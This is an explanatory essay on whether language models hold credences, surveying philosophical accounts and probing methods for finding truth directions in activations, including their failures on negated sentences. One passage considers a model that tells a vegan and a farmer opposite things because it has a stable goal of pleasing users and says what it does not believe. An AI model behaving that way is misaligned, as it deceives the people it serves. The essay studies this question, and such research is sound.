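# Internal States as Degrees of Belief in Language Models

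## Degrees of belief and what goes on inside a language model

A large language model is a program, like those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text by repeatedly predicting how a text will continue. Suppose a user asks one whether eating meat is wrong, and it answers that it is "quite unsure". If a person said this, they would normally be reporting a state of mind somewhere between conviction and disbelief, which also shows in what they eat and how they argue with friends. Philosophers call such a state a credence, or degree of belief. The model's words may report an internal state that plays a similar part, or training may have made those words likely after that kind of question. Some researchers hope to find out by examining the numbers the model computes. If the model has a credence, it would be a pattern in those numbers that a suitable instrument could read.

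Developers influence a model's wording. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the character it wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic explained in the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, that the description plays a crucial part in training and directly shapes what Claude does. In the description, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to approach moral questions with the rigour and humility that empirical ones deserve, and to recognise that it can try to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". (Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that 80% of the claims given 0.8 are true. Metaethical positions are views about what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true.) They also want Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it actually has. That instruction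 presupposes that the model has a degree of confidence separate from the one it conveys. But a model that had absorbed only the document's tone would express the same doubt about meat.

A model's statement that it is unsure is, taken alone, weak evidence that it is. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, set self-reports aside because training makes models good at mimicking human language through mechanisms unlike those that produce it in people. This weakens the usual inference that a speaker who says "I'm unsure" is unsure. They leave open that a model's reports could count as evidence under the right circumstances, which nobody yet understands well.

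### Credence as a construct and as a cause

A credence is an attitude to a proposition. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Eating meat is wrong" and its French translation express the same proposition. Credences usually range from 0, which is certainty that the proposition is false, to 1, which is certainty that it is true. In an example from *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), someone whose credence in rain today is 0.25 thinks the chance of rain is one in four.

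A credence can guide action when combined with a measure of how much the outcomes matter, which decision theorists call utility. Suppose carrying an umbrella means losing 1 unit of utility and getting soaked means losing 10. At a credence of 0.25 that it will rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so taking it is better. At a credence of 0.05, the expected loss is only 0.5, so leaving it is better. The two options are equally good at a credence of 0.1.

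One can also run the calculation backwards. An observer who knows the costs and sees the person pick up the umbrella can infer a credence of at least 0.1, and further choices at other stakes would narrow it down. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey proposed measuring degrees of belief through the bets a person would accept, and in the 1950s Leonard Savage worked out a full theory on these lines. Savage starts from preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Suppose the preferences obey certain axioms, for instance that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Then there is exactly one credence function P, and a utility function u that is fixed except for its zero point and unit, such that the person always prefers the act f with the higher value of

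EU(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s. On the behaviourist reading, common in microeconomics, this is all there is to a credence. It is a construct that summarises choices, and nothing in the person's head need correspond to it. Mentalists hold that a credence is a real psychological state which, together with desires, causes the choices.

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models must mean them in the mentalist sense. These researchers cite as evidence the model's stated confidence or how often it repeats an answer, but a behaviourist would need a record of consistent choices. The researchers also hope that credences will give insight into how the model processes a question, which credences could not do if they were constructs that cause nothing. This seems right, and it matters here because a behaviourist could assign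 a model credences by offering it gambles and would have no reason to examine its internal states.

### Three views of what believing takes

Functionalists hold that a state is a credence because of its functional role, meaning what typically causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. A high credence in rain is whatever state dark clouds and bad forecasts tend to cause and that leads people who dislike getting wet to carry umbrellas. What the state is made of does not matter, so circuits might realise in a machine what neurons realise in people. Keeling and Street point out that attributing credences to language models requires this assumption, and that one can accept it for credences without accepting it for conscious experience, so a model might have credences and feel nothing. For the claim about meat, a functionalist would look for a state in the model that shifts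 with the considerations for and against the claim. Altering that state should alter the model's answers, its advice and the conclusions it draws.

Representationalists require an internal item that carries the content, here that eating meat is wrong, and that plays the right role. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein pair the conditions that theories of representation impose with experiments. Researchers test whether a state carries information by trying to predict a fact about the world from it, and they test whether it has effects by editing it. For example, after "I ate these", a model should assign "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If changing its internal marking of "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" the more likely word, the model was using that marking. Another condition, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that the inner items must influence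 behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.

The closest thing to a credence in Goldstein and Levinstein's survey comes from a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues. They trained networks on sequences generated by a process with hidden states, and found that the networks' internal numbers encoded, in an orderly geometric pattern, how probable each hidden state was given the sequence so far. The result is striking, but the experimenters knew exactly what pattern to look for because they knew the mathematics of the process. Nobody has comparable mathematics for a question like the ethics of eating meat. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires, because it is unclear whether the models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation.

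Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and infer in the fitting ways, whatever internal machinery supports this. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain explains the extraversion, but being an extravert consists in how one tends to act and react. He imagines an alien whose internal architecture is utterly unlike ours. It recoils from plaid dungarees, would buy a pair only as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He suggests that most people would happily say the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous.

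Schwitzgebel's own version also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences, which language models may lack, so he coins the term "belief*" for the pattern without the experience. A model has the belief* that P if it consistently affirms P when asked, often brings P up when relevant, rarely denies it or professes ignorance, usually draws the obvious conclusions from it, and keeps doing all this unless it gets new evidence. In March 2025 he judged that current models met this standard for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, and for little else. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first said iron, then counted to cobalt in the same answer. Those models have been superseded, but the test still applies. His list concerns outright belief. Adapting it to credences would mean testing whether the doubt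 about meat survives rewording and pressure from a user, and whether it shows when the model plans a menu or marks an essay on farming. Internal measurements would matter only if they helped predict such behavior.

The three views often agree, and many representationalists are also functionalists. The views disagree if, for example, a model has a stable internal state that favours one answer, but training has taught it to talk and act as though the question were open. A representationalist might count that state as a belief if it still had enough influence on the rest of the system. A dispositionalist would consider the model a borderline case of belief at best.

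### Tokens, layers and training

The internal states of a language model are lists of numbers called activations. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list with information from other tokens. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the model can use attention to identify the class as what "it" refers to. Each token has one list at each layer, often thousands of numbers long and specific to the text being processed. The model's weights are a different set of numbers, hundreds of billions of them in a large model, that determine how each layer transforms its input. They stay the same from one conversation to the next.

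From the final activations, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and rescales the scores into next-token probabilities, which add up to 1. To write text, the system typically picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process. A model that wrote "quite unsure" might therefore have written "inclined to say yes" on a second run. Keeling and Street stress that these probabilities apply to tokens, not propositions. If a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.3 after the words "Eating meat is", that number concerns which word comes next in such a text, and "delicious" may also be likely for reasons unrelated to ethics.

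The weights come from training. In pre-training, developers run the model on enormous amounts of existing text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. This yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on sample exchanges, and then on responses that people or other AI systems have rated. Raters can, for example, reward a hedged tone on moral questions.

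A model that learned to hedge in this way may still have internal states that its hedges reflect. Pre-training rewards token prediction, but Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a model does nothing else. Training rewards an output without specifying how the model should produce it. The model may have learned a stock phrase for contested topics, or it may have learned to track how well the arguments support a claim and choose its words accordingly. A single transcript could look the same either way, which is the main reason for examining the activations.

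### What a probe can read

An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A direction in that space is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives how far the activation lies along the direction. For the activation (2, −1, 0.5) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), this is 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6. A truth direction separates true sentences from false ones, with the true ones tending towards higher values.

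A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that predicts some property of a text from the activations alone. The simplest kind computes a score like the one above and checks it against a threshold. Researchers usually fit it to examples for which they already know the right answer. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that Li and colleagues (2023) trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could tell from its activations whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Researchers could check those predictions against the actual board, but they have nothing comparable for moral questions. Chalmers also says that probing suits belief-like attitudes but that it is not obvious how to extend it to probabilities, which matters for measuring credences.

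There is also a question of which beliefs a probe could reach. Chalmers separates occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, from dispositional ones, which are typically inactive but can become active. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and that belief is dispositional. Someone who is just now judging that France has won more medals than Australia has an occurrent attitude. In a neural network, Chalmers proposes, the activations would encode occurrent attitudes and the weights dispositional ones. (The vocabulary is unlucky. A dispositional attitude in this sense is a stored one, and one can accept that there are such things without being a dispositionalist about belief.)

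Probes read activations, so to measure a model's credence that eating meat is wrong, a researcher has to give it text on the subject and read the activations that text produces. People who ask what a model believes about meat usually mean a belief that lasts from one conversation to the next, and no single reading can establish that. If the readings agree across many wordings and settings, it is reasonable to infer that the weights store a credence. If the model's verdict changes with the prompt, Chalmers thinks it natural to say that the model makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. He compares this to what Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people, who may lack a definite belief on some matter and yet have something like a belief relative to a particular context.

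## What role an internal state must play to count as a credence

Functionalists agree that a credence is whatever plays a certain role, but they can disagree about what the role is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes this point about language agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and act. One functionalist may define belief through dispositions to behave and reason, which allows such agents to have beliefs. A psychofunctionalist, who takes the role from the empirical study of human cognition, may deny that they have beliefs because they work so differently inside than humans do. They could accept the same measurements of a model's activations and still disagree about whether it has a credence that eating meat is wrong.

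### The case for credences and its gaps

Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute credences to models mean the same kind of mental state that people have, with the same explanatory role. A merely similar state, which they call a "schmedence", would not be enough. Brains and computers can share this kind of state only if credences are multiply realisable, as functionalism allows. They suggest that the simplest way to secure this is to add computationalism, the view that these functional states are computational.

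Their argument that models have such states is an inference to the best explanation, where one infers that something exists because it would best explain what one observes. Suppose a model navigates a simulated environment with typed commands such as "move left" and then describes the layout correctly. One explanation is that it has internal states corresponding to degrees of confidence about where things are. Philosophers of science argue similarly that the success of physics would be a miracle if nothing like electrons existed.

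Keeling and Street think the inference is too quick. The model may only have learned statistical patterns in language that are good enough for predicting words in navigation tasks. Probes offer some support for the richer explanation, because they can use a model's activations to predict better than chance whether a sentence is true. This makes it plausible that models have some kind of attitude to propositions, but the attitudes might not be belief-like. If a model had desires about propositions, and these were stronger for true propositions than for false ones, a probe could predict truth from the strength of the desires.

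The possibility that an internal state is a desire rather than a belief sounds less contrived for moral sentences than for sentences about capital cities. A state that is high for "people should keep promises" could easily be something like a preference that they do. Chalmers explains why the difference matters with an example in which a system might either believe that members of some group are often denied loans or have that as a goal. One way to distinguish beliefs from desires is to change the evidence. If a model reads that the local bakery has closed, a belief-like state about the bakery being open should fall, while a desire for it to be open could stay the same.

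A belief-like state might also lack a degree. A credence pairs a proposition with a quantity, but a model could instead sort sentences into true, false and unsettled, with no finer gradations. A probe would still return a continuous score, because it computes a weighted sum of activations. Two sentences sorted as true might score 1.6 and 0.9 because one was longer or more awkwardly phrased. To show that the score measures confidence, researchers would need evidence that it rises and falls with the strength of the evidence the model receives, and that the model behaves differently when the score changes. Keeling and Street concluded in 2024 that language models plausibly have credences but that the evidence was inconclusive. If models have no credences, every attribution of a particular credence to them is mistaken.

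### Behaviour and internal access

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what a representation in a model would need in order to count as belief-like. They begin with the methods that work on people. Besides offering bets, one can pay a person by a rule that makes honesty the best policy, such as the Brier score. Someone who announces a credence of x in a proposition receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. For a person whose real credence is 0.7, announcing 0.7 has an expected payment of

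1 − 0.7 × 0.09 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.79,

while announcing 0.9 to sound more confident lowers it to 0.75. The expected payment is always highest when x equals the real credence.

These methods rely on the person wanting the money. A model cannot receive a payment, and it is unclear whether it would care about one. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. But researchers can read every activation in a model, change one and see what happens, and restart the model with no memory of the last trial, which no psychologist can do with a person. So Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false, or with a level of confidence, and whose tags the model uses to produce text. They accept that many accounts of belief require no such mechanism. They depart from behaviourist theories because the evidence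 about language models is mostly internal, whereas for most of history the evidence about people was mostly behavioural.

Behavioural evidence has since become much better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one number per case could predict what a model does across many kinds of question. They used three settings: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. In each setting they took 500 cases and asked for 16 outputs per case. Some prompts asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some for a decision under stated costs or betting odds. They then assumed that a hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers on a case. For a yes-or-no decision, their main model was

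log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · log(z / (1 − z)),

where p is the probability that the language model says yes, and a and b are fixed for each type of question. With b positive, a yes becomes steadily more likely as z rises.

For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could estimate z from the answers to the probability questions and use it to predict the decisions, or estimate it from the decisions and predict the answers. Their predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Allowing a second hidden number for each case brought no detectable improvement, which counts against the idea that the models' answers came from several unrelated dispositions.

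This is strong evidence for an interpretationist, who thinks that having beliefs is just behaving in ways that can be predicted well by attributing beliefs and desires. It is weaker evidence for a mentalist, because all 16 answers concern the same patient, and separate habits of weighing the patient's age and medical history in similar ways would also produce answers consistent with one another. Researchers would have to intervene on the model to find out whether one internal state produces the answers. The statistical method does not require the right answers, so researchers could try it on moral claims, although a bet on whether eating meat is wrong could never be settled.

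### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria. One is accuracy: what a probe or other decoder reads from the representation should be mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. If the representation has degrees, it should also do well by a scoring rule like the one above. They require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model succeeds at its tasks. Donald Davidson similarly argued that one cannot begin to interpret a speaker of an unknown language without assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs about obvious matters are true.

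Accuracy can only be tested where the answers are settled. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" from the test set, and "eating meat is wrong" would have to be excluded too. On the remaining sentences, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that other researchers had selected for accuracy alone. The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

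Coherence requires that the readings for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, that a conjunction never score higher than either of its parts, and that a paraphrase leave the reading unchanged. The method should also work on logical combinations, so if it gives a reading for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author", it should give one for the two joined by "and". We can check coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so credences in the two must add up to 1, and the same holds for eating meat being wrong and its not being wrong. But coherence is not enough to make an internal state a credence, because a representation of what most Westerners believe, or of what is true in some fictional world, could also be roughly coherent.

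Uniformity means that one way of decoding the representation works across subjects, from the positions of cities to the sizes of numbers. If the truth direction pointed one way for geography and the opposite way for arithmetic, the representation would not be uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently in each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but we would have to work out where to find them for every new subject. They cite some weak evidence that current models don't meet the requirement, since Marks and Tegmark found different directions even for plain and negated statements about cities. Uniformity is also not sufficient on its own, because a direction that marks sentences that sound like an encyclopaedia, whether or not they are true, could be the same for every subject.

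The remaining criterion, use, requires that when the model produces text, it draws on the representation as one draws on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. Suppose researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model now recommends the newspaper because it offers at least some protection. This would be evidence of use, because a less accurate belief has led to a worse but understandable choice. The test is harder to apply to beliefs than to grammatical number, where researchers know which word should change. The effect of editing a belief depends on what else the model is trying to do, since accurate information helps both honest and deceptive systems. A state can also have effects without being a belief, as the representation of grammatical number does.

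All four criteria come in degrees. Psychologists explain people's behaviour by their credences even though those credences violate the probability axioms. Suppose a probe gives 0.7 for "eating meat is wrong" and 0.6 for its negation. These add up to 1.3 instead of 1, but lowering each by 0.15 would make them coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that readings for sets of factual statements were seldom exactly coherent, but that modest adjustments were generally enough to make them so. Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold for the criteria. They think that the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as belief-like, and that if none of a model's representations meets them well, it would be much less useful to say that the model has beliefs.

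Herrmann and Levinstein openly combine criteria for what makes something a belief with criteria for what makes it convenient to study. A model whose moral credences were all badly mistaken would still have moral credences. Researchers cannot test accuracy on moral sentences and can only hope that uniformity extends to them, so they must rely mainly on coherence and use.

None of the four concerns how the state should respond to new evidence, which is a large part of what a credence does in people. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss the standard Bayesian rule, on which a person who learns E should move from the old credence in a claim to the old credence in that claim given E. Take someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain who thinks dark clouds gather on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. On seeing dark clouds, the person should move to

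(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) ≈ 0.57.

They leave open whether to require anything like this of models, partly because probing methods were too immature to test it. The omission matters because following the evidence would best distinguish a credence from the truth-correlated desire that worries Keeling and Street.

### Can a text predictor's states aim at truth?

On one view of belief, a state could do well on all four criteria and still not be a belief. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) first distinguish carrying information from believing. A dictionary carries information about the world, and tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but neither believes anything. Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states do more than this and represent the world. They think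 this is still not enough, because imagining also represents the world but, unlike belief, does not have truth as its standard of correctness. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake, while someone who falsely believes it has, even if the belief makes them more confident in the kitchen.

A base model's training adjusts its internal states to help it assign accurate probabilities to the next token. By that standard, a state works as it should if it improves the predictions, whether or not what it represents is true. A true picture of the world will often help, but if a simpler, false picture fitted the training text better, it would meet the standard too. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that the states of a base model are not beliefs. They argue similarly that base models need not be coherent, because these models learn from texts that contradict one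 another, whereas people learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

Hofweber and colleagues think post-training can change this. If raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness, and truth can become part of what those states are for. A camera feeding the model images might have the same effect, and so might training text that developers had chosen because it was true. Text that merely happened to be true would not, since the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can only reward answers that the raters believe are true. The gap between raters' beliefs and the truth is small for the capital of France but could be large for the ethics of eating meat. Raters disagree about that and may simply prefer answers that sound fair to everyone, in which case post-training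 would have given the model's moral states the function of producing such answers.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan made the closely related objection that a bare language model only predicts sequences and so does not really know anything. Levinstein and Herrmann reply, as Millière and Buckner do, that a model's training goal does not determine how the model achieves it. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection favours the spread of genes, yet it produced creatures that track the truth about some things some of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein add that some internal grasp of physics would help in predicting the words of a physics textbook.

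This reply shows that a base model may well have states that track the truth, but it does not yet answer Hofweber and colleagues. They already allow that a true picture of the world could be useful for prediction, but deny that this makes truth the standard for that picture. However, if serving another goal were enough to deprive a state of truth as its standard, human beliefs would lack that standard too, because the capacities behind them evolved because they aided survival and reproduction.

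Teleosemantic theories, which explain what a state represents by what it was selected for, suggest how a state can have both kinds of function. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the example of toads, which have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Selection favoured only toads that survived and bred, but responding to such objects became the states' function because it helped toads catch more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects a model's weights in a comparable way. If they are right, some of a base model's states could have the function of tracking facts, and Hofweber and colleagues distinguish too sharply between base models and assistants.

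If standards of correctness matter, whether a model has beliefs depends partly on its history. Two models with identical weights and activations could differ in whether they have beliefs because developers rewarded only one of them for truthfulness. No probe could detect that difference, and a functionalist who defines the role by present causes and effects would deny that it exists.

### From representation to action

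Goldstein and Levinstein's survey also covers theories on which a representation must mirror the structure of what it represents, as a map mirrors distances. In one experiment they describe, Patel and Pavlick gave the text-only model GPT-3 examples that matched names for shades of red with numerical colour codes. GPT-3 could then predict the codes for shades of blue, which suggests it had already learned how the colours relate to one another. But a model could represent colours without having beliefs about them. Goldstein and Levinstein think beliefs also require suitable dispositions to act. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom believing P means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true, which implies that anything with beliefs must also have desires.

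Goldstein and Levinstein's best candidates are agents that write software. Such an agent divides a task into steps, writes and tests the code, and changes its plan when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent has beliefs about the code and wants to give the user what they asked for. Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate because the user supplies the goal, and because pre-training, post-training and the current instructions all shape the behaviour with no clear order of priority, so what looks like a desire could be a mix of competing tendencies.

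Goldstein and Levinstein regard unstable behaviour as the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. Suppose a model tells a vegan that eating meat is wrong and tells a cattle farmer that it is fine. One explanation is that the model has no view. Another, which they take seriously, is that it has a stable goal of pleasing the user and says things it doesn't believe. The transcripts alone may not be enough to tell which explanation is right. If researchers found an internal state that stayed the same in both conversations and guided the model's behaviour elsewhere, that would favour the second. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to settle such questions more easily than interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. Even so, a representation that failed to guide behaviour across different prompts would hardly count as a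 belief on either view.

### Attitudes without minds

Much of this dispute is about whether a machine can have mental states, and Chalmers proposes a way to proceed without settling that question. His project, propositional interpretability, explains what an AI system does in terms of attitudes to propositions. Its long-term aim is a "thought log" listing these attitudes as they arise. The log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with credence 0.8, that a certain queen move will win. For researchers who want to avoid questions about minds, Chalmers introduces "generalized propositional attitudes". A thermostat has no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70. These states count as generalized attitudes and help explain when the heating comes on. Chalmers also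 suspects that there are several notions of belief, and that disputes about which is the real one are partly verbal.

For some purposes a generalized credence would be enough. Anthropic wants Claude to convey no more and no less confidence than it has. A researcher could check this by comparing Claude's wording with an internal state that behaves like a degree of confidence, whether or not Claude has a mind. But if a thermostat qualifies, then finding a generalized credence about eating meat shows much less than most people would take the word "believes" to mean. The approach also leaves the role unspecified. Chalmers acknowledges that someone must define precisely what each generalized attitude requires.

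A state also has to be about the right proposition. Chalmers describes two principles that philosophers use to determine what a state is about. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. According to the use principle, it represents whatever the processing and behaviour it drives are directed at. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy, so philosophers increasingly appeal to both principles. Wrongness is about as abstract as democracy, and researchers have no agreed list of wrong acts to correlate with a model's activations. Most of the evidence that a state concerns wrongness rather than, say, public disapproval will therefore have to come from what the model does with the state.

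The table collects these requirements for a model's credence that eating meat is wrong. Researchers could run most of the tests on any candidate state, but the last row applies only if Hofweber and colleagues are right about standards of correctness.

| Part of the role | What to expect of a credence that eating meat is wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | It rises with good arguments for the claim and falls with good arguments against it. Flattery and the user's wishes leave it alone. | Add an argument, then separately change what the user wants to hear, and read the state each time. |
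| Effects | It shapes advice, plans and conclusions as well as direct answers. | Alter the state and see whether a menu or an essay mark changes in an intelligible way. |
| Relations to other credences | It and the credence in the negation add up to about 1. Paraphrases give the same reading. | Compare readings across negations, conjunctions and rewordings. |
| Relations to goals | The same credence leads to different choices when the stakes differ. | Keep the arguments fixed, vary the costs of each option, and check that the choice changes while the state does not. |
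| Degree | Stronger evidence moves it further, and a higher value makes the model readier to act on the claim. | Present evidence of graded strength, and alter the state by graded amounts. |
| Aim at truth (disputed) | It exists partly because it helped the model to give true answers. | Examine what developers rewarded in training, since activations cannot show this. |

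## How a truth direction is found and what else it might track

Researchers need a candidate state before they can run such tests. The usual candidate is a truth direction, which is surprisingly easy to fit for simple factual sentences. Showing that the direction tracks truth is harder, because the true sentences researchers use also differ from the false ones in other ways. A true sentence about Paris, for example, also sounds familiar, and most people believe it.

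### From labelled sentences to a direction

The procedure starts with a set of sentences, about half of them indisputably true and the rest indisputably false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote most of theirs from templates: a city is in a country, a Spanish word means an English one, one number is larger than another. The researcher runs each sentence through the model and saves the activation at a chosen token and layer. The token is normally at or near the end of the sentence, often the full stop, because these models pass information only forwards. The activation there can draw on the whole sentence, whereas the activation at "The" in "The earth is round" can't reflect the word "round".

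Choosing the layer involves more guesswork. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers because they expected a model to process grammar before it evaluates truth. Marks and Tegmark swapped activations between a run on a true sentence and a run on a false one, and looked for places where the swap changed the model's answer. In LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, this led them to layer 15.

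Each sentence is now a point with a label. The simplest way to get a direction is to average the activations of the true sentences (μ⁺), average those of the false ones (μ⁻), and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

To score a new sentence, one takes its activation, subtracts the average of all the training activations to get x, and computes θ · x, which is the entry-by-entry multiplication and sum described earlier. The logistic function then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1:

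p(x) = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and the probe classifies anything above that as true.

Logistic regression, a common alternative, uses the same formula with a direction w in place of θ. It finds w by repeated small adjustments that reduce

−Σ [yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))],

where yᵢ is 1 if training sentence i is true and 0 if it is false. The penalty is large when the probe gives a true sentence a value near 0 or a false one a value near 1.

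Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Suppose activations also vary with sentence length, along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference, which helps separate true from false training sentences but turns w away from the direction along which the model represents truth. The difference of means avoids this tilt if true and false sentences have the same mix of lengths. Marks and Tegmark found the two methods about equally accurate in larger models, but shifting activations along the difference of means usually changed the model's answers more.

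Researchers then test the fitted probe on sentences that were not used to fit it, preferably about another subject. They often report its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and 0 means that every false sentence scored above every true one. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could create this separation by itself. They fitted four kinds of probe to Llama-3.1-8B with sentences about animals, and all four reached 1.0 on new sentences. When they gave the model random weights instead, the probes reached only 0.50 to 0.58, so the separation comes from the model's training.

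### Searching without labels

The need for labels is a serious limitation for studying moral beliefs. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels. They developed it because people may be unable to check what future models say. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features share, since exactly one of a statement and its negation must be true.

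Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The most obvious difference between the two resulting activations is just the final word. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. They then fit a probe p(x) = σ(θ · x + b) that makes the following as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

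[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

Here x⁺ is the "Yes" version and x⁻ the "No" version. The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two values add up to 1, which would also be true of a probe that returned 0.5 for everything. The second term, the confidence loss, is 0.25 per question for such a probe, but only 0.01 for values of 0.9 and 0.1. If both versions get 0.9, the total loss is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. The formula does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so for their evaluation Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate.

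Across ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes fitted with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real ones, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy was 82.1% before the change and 83.8% after, so the model's activations apparently still carried information that its answers no longer reflected.

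Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, an earlier Meta model, using plain factual sentences and their negations. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, where 50% is the worst possible score if one may choose which end of the probe's scale counts as true. In the last layer, the probe gave plain sentences 0.97 on average and negated ones 0.04. It was detecting the word "not", even though Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted the averages as Burns and colleagues recommend. Such a probe satisfies both losses almost perfectly, because exactly one sentence in each pair contains a negation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues more generally that removing the most prominent difference between the two versions leaves the next most prominent one, which may not be knowledge either.

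### The trouble with "not"

Probes trained with labels also failed on negated sentences. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 sentences on six subjects. Their probe was a small neural network, so it did not have to rely on a single direction. They trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed through some peculiarity of one subject. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b and found that they did poorly on negated sentences. On negated science facts, accuracy was 37% to 41%. Adding the plain science facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training set raised it only to between 53% and 60%.

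A probe that picked up nothing relevant in negated sentences would be right about half the time. These probes were right only 37% of the time, so they must have been picking up something that correlates with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. An imaginary model with only two numbers per activation shows how this can happen.

| Sentence | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
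|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

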